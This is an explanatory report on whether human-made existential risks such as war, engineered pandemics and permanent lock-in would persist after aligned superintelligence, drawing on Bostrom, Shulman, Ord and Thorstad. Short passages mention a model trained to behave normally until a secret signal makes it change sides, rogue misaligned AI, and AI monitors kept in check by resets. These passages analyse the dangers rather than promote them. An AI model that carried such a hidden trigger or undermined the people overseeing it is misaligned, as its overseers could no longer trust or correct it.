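# Would Human-Made Catastrophic Risks Remain After Aligned Superintelligence?

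## What the question asks

The question assumes that people build AI far more capable than themselves and that it does what it should. The issue is whether a civilisation with such help could still ruin itself through war, cheap weapons, manipulation of belief, dangerous physics or a lasting moral mistake. Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about machines that escape human control. The smaller literature on this question comes from existential-risk studies, economics, physics and futurism. Nearly all of its arguments are conditional and many are speculative, because no one has seen such a world.

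Suppose an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues what its designers or users intend, has existed for twenty years. Disease and poverty are nearly gone, but several states, a few dozen firms and many sects still want incompatible things. Two states claim the same stretch of the Moon. A firm plans a physics experiment that its neighbours fear. One sect wants everyone to share its faith, and another, much smaller, thinks humanity should stop existing. Better medicine and higher incomes do not settle these disputes, because they are about other things.

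Quite a lot could still go wrong even if no AI disobeyed anyone. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an early catalogue of the ways humanity could end, describes a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" who makes a virus that spreads unnoticed and then kills most of its hosts. It also describes rival states arming themselves with microscopic self-replicating machines until a crisis leads to war.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says the leading AI companies aim to build something of the kind. A singularity is a period of very fast technological change driven by AI that improves AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes that process as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research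 effort, which yields more capable AI. Davidson does not think the loop must speed up, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. "Post-singularity" means after such a period. If superintelligence arrived more slowly, the same question would arise, but institutions would have longer to prepare for it.

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. This definition follows Bostrom's. He counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasts ten years, as horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. A disaster that sets civilisation back to the technology of a century or more earlier, without ending it, is a catastrophic setback. It becomes existential only if the survivors never recover, perhaps because their ancestors burned the easily extracted coal and oil.

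An existential catastrophe also does not have to kill anyone. Bostrom sorts such catastrophes into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (people survive but never develop much further), shrieks (an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation slowly and permanently loses what people value). A rich, healthy, peaceful society could undergo a shriek or a whimper, and its members might not notice.

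Human-made risks come from what people build, do and decide, accidents included, while natural risks come from sources such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Some risks have both kinds of cause. For example, a disease may arise in nature and spread widely because of air travel. Bostrom dates the first human-made existential risk to the first atomic explosion, when some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to act on the probabilities supported by what they know at the time. If risk depends on knowledge in this way, an aligned superintelligence could remove some risks just by answering questions in physics, though it could also discover new ones.

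### What "benevolent AI" might mean

People who picture a good outcome often speak of "benevolent AI", and the phrase covers at least three different assumptions.

Suppose an aligned AI is one that does what its user intends. If a sect that wants humanity to end asks it for a pathogen design and gets one that works, the AI is still perfectly aligned. Safety then depends on what the least scrupulous person with access does, and on whether everyone else, with AI of their own, can detect and stop an attack in time.

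If AI instead obeys a legitimate authority, it refuses to help the sect but still plans war for the two states with claims on the Moon, because each government is the legitimate authority over its own systems. This is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers each control advanced AI. War between states is no longer a risk if there is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single authority at the highest level that can prevent threats to itself. The outcome then depends on the character of that authority, and an AI that follows its instructions exactly could still produce a shriek. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a small group controlling the first superintelligence could choose its goals, and that the later world might "reflect only the idiosyncratic values" of its owners.

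Suppose, finally, that AI is benevolent, which ought to mean that it acts for the good of everyone affected. It refuses to help the sect or either government, but some risks remain. It may not foresee what an unprecedented experiment will do, or it may lack the power to stop somebody else's obedient AI. It may also be wrong about what is good, or know what is good but be unable to bring it about. As an example of this last failure, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suggests that aligned AI might not overcome the political and technical barriers to better lives for farmed and wild animals, and that the suffering could be large enough to make the whole future worse than nothing.

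So the answer depends on what kind of aligned superintelligence we assume. If AI obeys any user, the danger remains unless defence turns out to be much easier than attack. If an AI is benevolent towards everyone and strong enough to enforce its judgement, most deliberate catastrophes are ruled out by assumption, and the remaining debate is about mistakes and whether anyone should hold such power. Optimists and pessimists probably disagree in part because they assume different kinds of AI.

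All of this is hypothetical as of December 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models to be low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on alignment training or safeguards. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

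### A danger met once, or in every century

Some risks, called transition risks, exist only while the world is moving to superintelligence. For example, a state that expects its rival to have superintelligence next year has a reason to attack this year, but that reason disappears once the race is over. Other risks recur. If any group in any century can start a ruinous war, each century brings a new chance of one, even if the previous century had none.

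The two behave very differently over long periods. Let r be the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a given century for a civilisation that has survived so far. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r. The chance of getting through two is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and the chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − r)^n

Small risks compound over time. With a 1% risk per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

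| Hazard per century | Survive 100 centuries | Survive 1,000 centuries | Survive 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 37% recurs along the diagonal because the chance of survival falls to roughly 1/e, where e is about 2.718, whenever the number of centuries equals 1/r. Making the world a hundred times safer therefore makes it last only about a hundred times longer. Over a single century, a transition risk of 10% followed by perfect safety is ten times worse than a recurring risk of 1%. Within eleven centuries, however, the recurring 1% produces the greater cumulative risk, which continues to grow.

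The formula assumes that r stays the same. If r varies, the chance of survival is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, and the outlook can be much better. A risk that starts at 10% and halves every century leaves about an 81% chance of surviving for ever, whereas any constant risk, however small, leaves no chance. This is why so much of the literature is about existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. A risk that is small by present standards is still too high for a civilisation that hopes to last for millions of centuries.

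The same arithmetic explains why natural hazards get so little attention. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the odds of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Bostrom accepts the general point but warns that only survivors can look back, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. We have no such record for the technologies that a superintelligence might invent.

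MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the importance of reducing risk this century depends on how risk changes over time. If risk is high now but falls later, surviving the present makes an enormous future possible. If it stays high, the expected future is short whatever anyone does this century, and the case for treating this century's risk as overwhelmingly important is much weaker. Thorstad (2022) develops a set of models from this observation in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*.

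### What it would mean for risk to grow with the possible good

Another worry is that the danger grows with the potential gain. This worry conflates three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that the powers that make a wonderful future possible also make catastrophe more likely. Bostrom gives a small-scale example from biology. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. If each medical advance brings a few such discoveries, r rises as life gets better.

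Another claim is that the stakes can rise even if the chance of catastrophe stays the same, because a civilisation of trillions has more to lose than one of billions. If the future is worth 100 units and the chance of losing it is 1%, the expected loss is 1 unit. If the future is worth 10,000 units and the chance is still 1%, the expected loss is 100 units, even though nobody is in greater danger than before.

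The remaining claim is that the worst possible future gets worse as the best possible future gets better, even if bad outcomes become no more likely and no more good futures are at stake than before. Extinction sets the value of the future at zero, but some futures may be worse than that, and the technology that could support vast numbers of happy lives could also support vast numbers of wretched ones. Bostrom's stable, intolerant world government is an early version of this idea, and the animal suffering that Rethink Priorities describes is another.

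The claims about probability and stakes are also in tension, because a rising hazard shortens the expected future and so leaves less to lose. Anyone who argues that, century after century, post-singularity risk will be very high and the stakes astronomical has to explain how a civilisation facing that risk would last long enough to have so much to lose.

### The time of perils, from Sagan to Ord

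The hopeful pattern takes its name, the "time of perils", from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In a 1994 passage that MacAskill quotes, Sagan imagined planet after planet on which a species discovers science and soon afterwards the means to destroy itself. Some of these civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through "the time of perils", while the others perish. The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

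The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he added that if humanity acted wisely over those centuries, it would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill observes that Parfit's books assert this without arguing for it. Parfit's one argument, given in a 2015 talk, was that once people had settled other worlds, a single disaster such as an asteroid could no longer destroy them all. The argument is weaker against enemies, because they can also travel to other worlds.

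Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risk and catalogued the main examples. It also shifted the emphasis to human activity, which accounts for the top risks in each of its four categories. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. The paper discusses superintelligence both as a machine with the wrong goals and as a tool controlled by a few people, so it already contained the question of this report, though Bostrom did not treat it separately.

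Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is named for the era that began with the first atomic bomb. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports Ord's view that humanity has since been a greater danger to itself than nature is. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If that risk recurred every century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving a thousand years, though Ord does not expect it to recur. Unaligned AI accounts for about ten percentage points of the risk, and engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers each add roughly three. Subtracting unaligned AI leaves roughly two-fifths of the risk. These figures are one careful author's judgements, not measurements, and they describe a world without a superintelligence to help reduce the remaining risk.

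The newest part of the debate is whether such help would be enough. Rethink Priorities describes a common view among people who worry about AI, that aligned AI will also deal with the other existential threats and end the time of perils. The researcher Carl Shulman expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and the EA Forum reproduces his list of reasons. Rethink Priorities breaks the wider argument, including its moral assumptions, into 18 premises and thinks it reasonable to give the argument as a whole a low probability. It could fail, for example, if a second deadly obstacle comes later, or if aligned AI advances dangerous technologies such as bioengineering faster than anyone learns to manage them.

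## The case that aligned AI would end the danger

Carl Shulman posted his list of seven reasons in September 2022 as a comment on "The discount rate is not zero", according to an EA Forum entry created by a contributor named Pablo. Shulman thinks civilisation is more likely than not to reach a robust state. He puts the risk of catastrophe in that state at about one in a million per century, leaving aside such things as divine intervention. Ord's estimate for the present century is more than 150,000 times higher, so the seven reasons must account for a very large drop in risk.

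### Seven reasons to expect safety

Four of the reasons are about surviving a disaster. Shulman expects wealth and technology to make people immune to natural disasters. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years. AI could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. People would need food that grows without sunlight, and somebody would have to keep paying for it during the very long gaps between such disasters. Even if all this works, it removes little of the total existential risk, because Ord puts natural existential risk this century at only about one in 10,000.

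The same preparations would help neutral countries through a nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. A nuclear war could still destroy the countries that fought it, but it would no longer starve everyone else. Shulman has to assume that some countries stay neutral and nobody aims at them, and that future weapons resemble present ones, whose worst effect on distant bystanders comes through the climate.

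Cheap local production would help society recover after a catastrophe. Factories now depend on parts from many countries, so a big enough shock could stop production nearly everywhere. Shulman expects industry to become more like information goods, with short supply chains that can be rebuilt. If a town could make most of what it needs from digital designs, any town that still had the designs, the machines and some power could start again. A collapse that might otherwise have been permanent would become a catastrophic setback or something milder. However, machines able to make most things could also make weapons.

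Space settlement protects against any disaster that stays in one place, as Parfit also argued. This protection requires that the settlements can support themselves and that the danger cannot follow them. *Charting the precipice* summarizes the optimistic case, which relies on aligned AI to make space settlement possible.

Shulman's other three reasons are about prevention. He expects cheap sensors everywhere to detect engineered diseases early, barriers to keep the germs from reaching people, and sterilising equipment to destroy them. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that better surveillance networks and more flexible sensors would have identified COVID-19 when the first patients came into hospitals in Wuhan. He estimated that the pandemic did more than $10 trillion in damage and thought $100 billion a year a reasonable price for preventing the next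 one. For this to work, the equipment has to be cheap enough for poor countries and present even in places whose rulers do not want it, and an attacker must not be able to design a germ that gets past it.

Aligned AI would also block misaligned AI. When someone objected that attacks by rogue systems might carry an extinction risk of 1–5% per century, Shulman replied that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it has so much room to grow. He estimated that the solar system could support trillions of AIs for every person now alive. Once aligned AIs fill that space, a new rogue AI would have no spare energy to use, would be vastly outnumbered, and would have no special advantage over the AIs policing it. This seems right if the aligned systems expand first and their faults are independent. If they all share one flawed design, their numbers would provide much less protection.

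Only the seventh reason deals directly with war between states, and the case depends mostly on it. Shulman argues that advanced technology makes stable policies possible, so the same AI police could enforce a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. For example, two rival states could sign such a treaty and jointly build or inspect the AI that runs both their armed forces. If either government later ordered an attack, its own army would refuse. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that these systems would also have to resist illegal reprogramming. Otherwise, a general whose order was refused could reprogram the army to obey.

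The two governments must also be able to check what they have built. Shulman thinks this would be fairly easy in a technologically mature society, where each side could train its own AI from textbook knowledge and ask it for an opinion. It is much harder early on, which may be when rivals most need the treaty. The side that is ahead may not want to hand over its best system for inspection, because that system is most of its bargaining power. A developer can also train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal and then change sides. Shulman compares this to Windows, which Russia or China can search for back doors without being sure of finding every one. He calls for more technical research on the problem.

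### One order at the top

Bostrom (2005) argues in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton can prevent threats to itself and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

Two states might each be able to build a weapon capable of destroying the other. Both would prefer that neither had it, but each fears being the one without it, so both build it. Better advice does not help much if neither can commit itself to keeping a promise. An authority above them can forbid the weapon and make sure nobody builds it, which ends the arms race. The same authority can stop a small sect from making a pathogen. Bostrom's definition of a singleton strictly covers only threats to the singleton itself, but a group that can end civilisation can also end the singleton.

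Bostrom describes other problems that perhaps only a singleton could solve. Rival powers might race to colonise space and waste resources that everyone could have shared. One group might get far ahead in technology and take what it wanted from the rest. Competition might also favour kinds of people or machines that nobody would have chosen, and a singleton could change what competition rewards.

A singleton need not be a conventional world government. It could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and that people rarely notice. It could even be a moral code that favours those who follow it, giving everyone else a reason to adopt it. Under this broad definition, Shulman's network of AI-enforced treaties would also be a singleton if it could stop every challenge to itself, so the two arguments overlap.

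Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. He points to the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. He also expects surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to make central control easier, although cryptography may make it harder. A state with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up. A disaster could persuade people that they need a common authority, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

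The historical trend is weak evidence because every larger unit so far has still had rivals outside it, and having none would be a different kind of change. But stability may not require eliminating all rivals. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that several powers keep what they have indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. The essay suggests that the advantage could last if people settle many star systems and each system is very hard to conquer.

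### How an institution could last for millions of years

States rarely last a thousand years, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all the causes of collapse they identify, which would make a promise to enforce a treaty for billions of years less absurd than it sounds. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They say states fall when foreigners invade, as the Allies did in ending Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, or when leaders die and their successors want something else. States also fall when new technology changes what people value, or when the army joins a rebellion.

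An institution must first preserve its purpose. A written constitution leaves gaps, and once its writers are dead, nobody can ask them how it applies to a new case. A digital mind that understood their intentions could still answer in a million years if its data survived. Error correction makes that possible. In the simplest method, a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong when the computer checks it, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five, and it keeps falling steeply as copies are added. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a single disaster, such as a meteor strike, could destroy every copy in a building. The institution would therefore also keep copies in many parts of the world and eventually in space.

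Keeping the institution's motives fixed is harder. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original AI, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a judgement.
- It briefs several copies in different ways, lets them argue and takes the majority view.
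- It often resets working systems to a tested state. Where a job needs long experience, copies with less experience supervise the one that has it.

Forethought compares this to the US Supreme Court being able to summon Madison and Hamilton. An institution that put preventing change above everything else could also forbid unsettling kinds of philosophy or halt technical progress altogether, which suggests the kind of moral harm a stable order might do.

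The last requirement is that nobody can overthrow the institution. If loyal AI does the work of soldiers, police and power-station staff, a mutiny or a general strike cannot bring it down. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise say that a regime could secure permanent loyalty far more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. Watching everybody else need not cost much. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote, chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall a long way. A rich society could then assign an AI watcher to every person for a small share of its output. They doubt that it would need to go so far, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

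A government would not need all of this at the start. If it can secure itself for ten years, it can use that time to prepare for the next twenty, and those twenty to prepare for the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and resisting opponents solid, but they are less certain of the argument about keeping AI aligned. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because even a stagnant society could achieve that. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They argue that people could build such a society but say little about whether anyone will. The methods would work as well for a tyranny as for a ban on biological weapons. The paper explains how Shulman's seventh reason might work, but it is not independent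 support for that reason because he is a co-author.

### How uncertainty lengthens the expected future

The arguments so far are that a safe state is possible and perhaps likely. Shulman makes another argument that works even for people who think a safe state is unlikely.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post that criticises Thorstad, begins with the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The author finds the first figure plausible, if depressing, but thinks the second is much too low because nobody can be sure that the annual risk is fixed. For example, superintelligence may turn out to be impossible, or it may be dangerous only during the transition to it.

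The mathematics comes from *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998), an economics paper on how to value a benefit that arrives centuries from now if we do not know what the interest rate will be. Weitzman showed that we should average the discount factors, meaning what a future dollar is worth today under each possible rate, rather than the rates themselves. Compound interest shrinks the high-rate cases to almost nothing, so in the far future only the lowest rate matters. Economists argued for years over whether this is the right way to treat money. Using the same method for survival is much less controversial, because averaging over the possibilities is an ordinary rule of probability.

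Suppose there is a 50% chance that risk stays at 1% per century for ever and a 50% chance that it falls to one in a million. The chance of surviving n centuries is

½ × 0.99^n + ½ × 0.999999^n

With a constant hazard rate of r per century, a civilisation lasts 1/r centuries on average. That is 100 centuries in the risky case and 1,000,000 in the safe one, so if the two cases are equally likely, the expected lifespan is about 500,000 centuries. Averaging the two rates first instead gives a risk of about 0.5% per century, and a civilisation with that constant risk lasts about 200 centuries on average. The first estimate is 2,500 times the second, although both start from the same beliefs.

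| Centuries | Chance of surviving so far | Chance if risk were always 0.5% | Risk in the next century, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 68% | 61% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 50% | 8% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.7% | 0.00014% |

The last column falls even though risk is constant within each of the two cases. Risky civilisations die out, so one that has survived 500 centuries is very probably safe.

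If p is the probability of the safe state, the expected survival time is

p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 100

The expected future is about 50,000 centuries at p = 5% and about 10,000 at p = 1%, which is still a hundred times longer than with no hope of safety. The safe state stops dominating the sum only when p falls to about one in 10,000. A sceptic who claims that the expected future is short must therefore be about 99.99% sure that safe states are out of reach. Shulman said that his opponent needed well over 99% confidence, which he found quite implausible. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author admitted that the figure was a subjective judgement.

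This is a strong argument, but it concerns average survival time, which can be very long even when the usual outcome is poor. With p at 1%, half of all such civilisations would be gone within about 70 centuries, and nearly all the expected survival time would come from the lucky 1%. Even at 50%, the median is only about 720 centuries. Someone who puts the chance of lasting safety at 1% can therefore accept the whole calculation and still expect the danger to remain after aligned AI. Shulman's argument shows that such a person should care a great deal about that 1%, but he needs the seven reasons to support the claim that aligned AI would probably end the danger.

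### Reaching the safe state, covering everyone and lasting

Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable state, but extinction is also a stable state. Suppose each century has a chance s of reaching safety and a chance r of catastrophe. The chance of reaching safety first is roughly s/(s + r), which is about five in six if s is 5% and r is 1%, but less than one in ten if s is 1% and r is 10%. Efforts to reach safety may also raise r. Bostrom warns, for example, that creating a singleton by force would be dangerous in a world where its opponents have significant power.

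The safe order must also cover every actor who could do enough harm. Shulman's first five reasons still hold if coverage has some gaps, because they limit the damage, but a single secret laboratory could defeat a treaty against a weapon that could kill everyone. Space makes full coverage harder. Bostrom says a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent colonies or aliens were within reach. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have a dominant institution stop unauthorised departures, since one group that got away could build a rival civilisation. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects any power that dominates Earth to face alien competition in roughly a billion years. That is a problem for treaties meant to last billions of years, but it hardly matters for the next million.

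The order would also have to last. Hanson suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that global governance may make the whole world more likely to decay. Today, when a state stagnates, others overtake it, its people leave, or it copies its neighbours. Bostrom concedes that these protections would not operate in a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. Resetting AI to its original state works well against corruption and forgetfulness, but it helps less if the original rules were mistaken or the world has changed too much for them to fit.

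Even a small chance that the safe state breaks down would greatly reduce the average. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance per century of breaking down and leaving the world with a 1% risk per century permanently. The safe case then lasts about 1,100 centuries instead of a million, and the average over both cases drops from 500,000 centuries to about 600. Even a one-in-a-million chance of breakdown per century would halve the original average. Weitzman noted a similar limit to his own result. If low interest rates persist for a very long time but not forever, the result holds for far-off centuries but fails for the millennia beyond them.

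## The case that risk would never fall close to zero

Shulman's safe state requires the hazard rate to fall more than 150,000-fold from Ord's estimate for this century and then stay down. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect such a fall. His main paper on the subject, *High risk, low reward*, is about how much it is worth doing to prevent existential catastrophe. Many people who favour large efforts to prevent it believe both that catastrophe is likely this century and that preventing it would be astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second unless risk soon falls by a lot. He grants his opponents their ethics, including the view that a future with more happy people is better, so the dispute is about what the future will be like.

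### Why the level of risk cancels out

The simplest version of the model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

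With r at 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. With r at 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves every later century as it was. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

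fr × v/r = fv

Because the risk level r cancels out, halving this century's risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. In the more dangerous world, the reduction is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect to survive for less time. Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only one century.

Thorstad tries more generous versions. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, the gain becomes fv/r. A 10% cut is then worth half a century when risk is 20% and 50 centuries when risk is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries at 20% risk and 49,950 at 0.2%. He also considers an action that cuts risk by 10% in every century, which is worth five-ninths of a century at a starting risk of 20%. In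 each version, higher risk means a smaller gain.

### How soon, how low and how lasting

The way out is the time-of-perils hypothesis. Suppose risk stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. By the earlier formula, the safe period is worth v(1 − s)/s to a civilisation that reaches it. Cutting this century's risk raises the chance of reaching it by fr(1 − r)^(N−1), because humanity still has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The total gain is

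fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it is always less than v. Only the second term can be very large. Thorstad calculates the result for a 10% cut when each dangerous century carries a 20% risk. The figures below are in units of v.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
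| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(One sentence in the paper attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

Reducing risk now is worth far less if the dangerous period is long, however safe the world becomes afterwards. At 20% risk per century, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries. Even if risk then fell to Shulman's one in a million, the 10% cut would be worth less than half a century. With only two dangerous centuries, it would be worth about 16,000 centuries.

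The formula also assumes that the low risk lasts. If two dangerous centuries are followed by ten perfectly safe ones, and risk then returns to 20%, the cut is worth about a quarter of a century. Raising that to 160 centuries would take roughly a million years of perfect safety. Thorstad (2023) makes a similar point in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* about surviving on Earth for a billion years. For even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, a constant risk would have to be below about two in a million per century.

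In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a December 2025 essay, Thorstad writes that accepting the strong form of the hypothesis means believing that risk is 10–20% this century, that it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

### Wisdom, wealth and space

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Since much more powerful technology is probably coming, the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Thorstad examines three arguments that it will fall instead.

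Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as any of them has now. That might make safety twenty times as important to its government, but the hypothesis requires a change of many thousandfold. As for patience, voters may reject a government that makes large sacrifices for the distant future.

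The argument about unity seems incomplete because it accounts for how much more a united world would care about safety, but not for how much more it could do about it, such as ending an arms race that neither rival wants.

The argument from wealth is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do in a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Thorstad calls it one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but doubts that it works, because in the model consumption creates the danger, whereas pessimists mainly fear technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. In addition, each country would rather let others pay for safety.

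Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of the risk. Thorstad thinks a group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would probably also be able to get it to Mars. Settlements in other star systems would have years of warning, but humanity probably won't build them for many millennia. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the chance of surviving even two millennia would be about 1%.

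In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) answers that a few survivors would be enough. Hostile software and dangerous ideologies can do harm only where somebody receives them, and some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons and cut off contact. War over such distances would be difficult, and there might be little to fight about. Rendall observes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war, presumably because they have little to do with each other.

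If ten settlements each had a 20% risk per century and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But their fates may not be independent, and if there is also a 0.1% chance per century of something that destroys all ten, the total risk cannot fall below 0.1%. One commenter on Rendall's post pointed out that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could probably reach the other settlements too. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to do that. His argument makes long survival more plausible, but it does not give a reason to expect settlements sooner. Aligned superintelligence might speed up settlement, but that is a different argument from the three that Thorstad rejects.

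### The footnote about AI

Thorstad's main paper does not address the claim that aligned AI would end the danger. In a footnote, he mentions that AI might put civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets the argument aside as too complicated for one paper. He acknowledged this limit in his 2022 summary, restricting his conclusion to arguments "which do not appeal to AI". In the working paper of the same year, he called the time-of-perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version he says only that it is not well supported. Rendall thinks leaving out AI "puts a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument. The argument omits the main reason anyone gives for expecting safety after aligned superintelligence.

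In October 2025, Thorstad told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that people often answer him by saying AI will become so intelligent so quickly that it will remove every other risk. He replied that anyone who claims AI will have such powers must explain where they would come from, and that the explanation is always some version of the singularity.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) had already disputed the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than any human. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, partly because fast growth often stops. For example, a model published in 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

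He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at their usual pace between 1971 and 2014 only because research spending rose enormously to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

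These figures come from research done by humans, and the dispute is about what happens when AI does the research. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a less extreme version of the hypothesis, in which technology progresses rapidly for a period once AI can contribute to AI research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* finds the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could credibly bring important changes quickly. Thorstad told Haimes that people who retreat to a weaker claim are changing the subject. That may be a fair complaint about the history of the term, but a weaker claim is enough here because, if superintelligence exists, it makes little difference to later safety whether it took eighteen months or eighty years to build.

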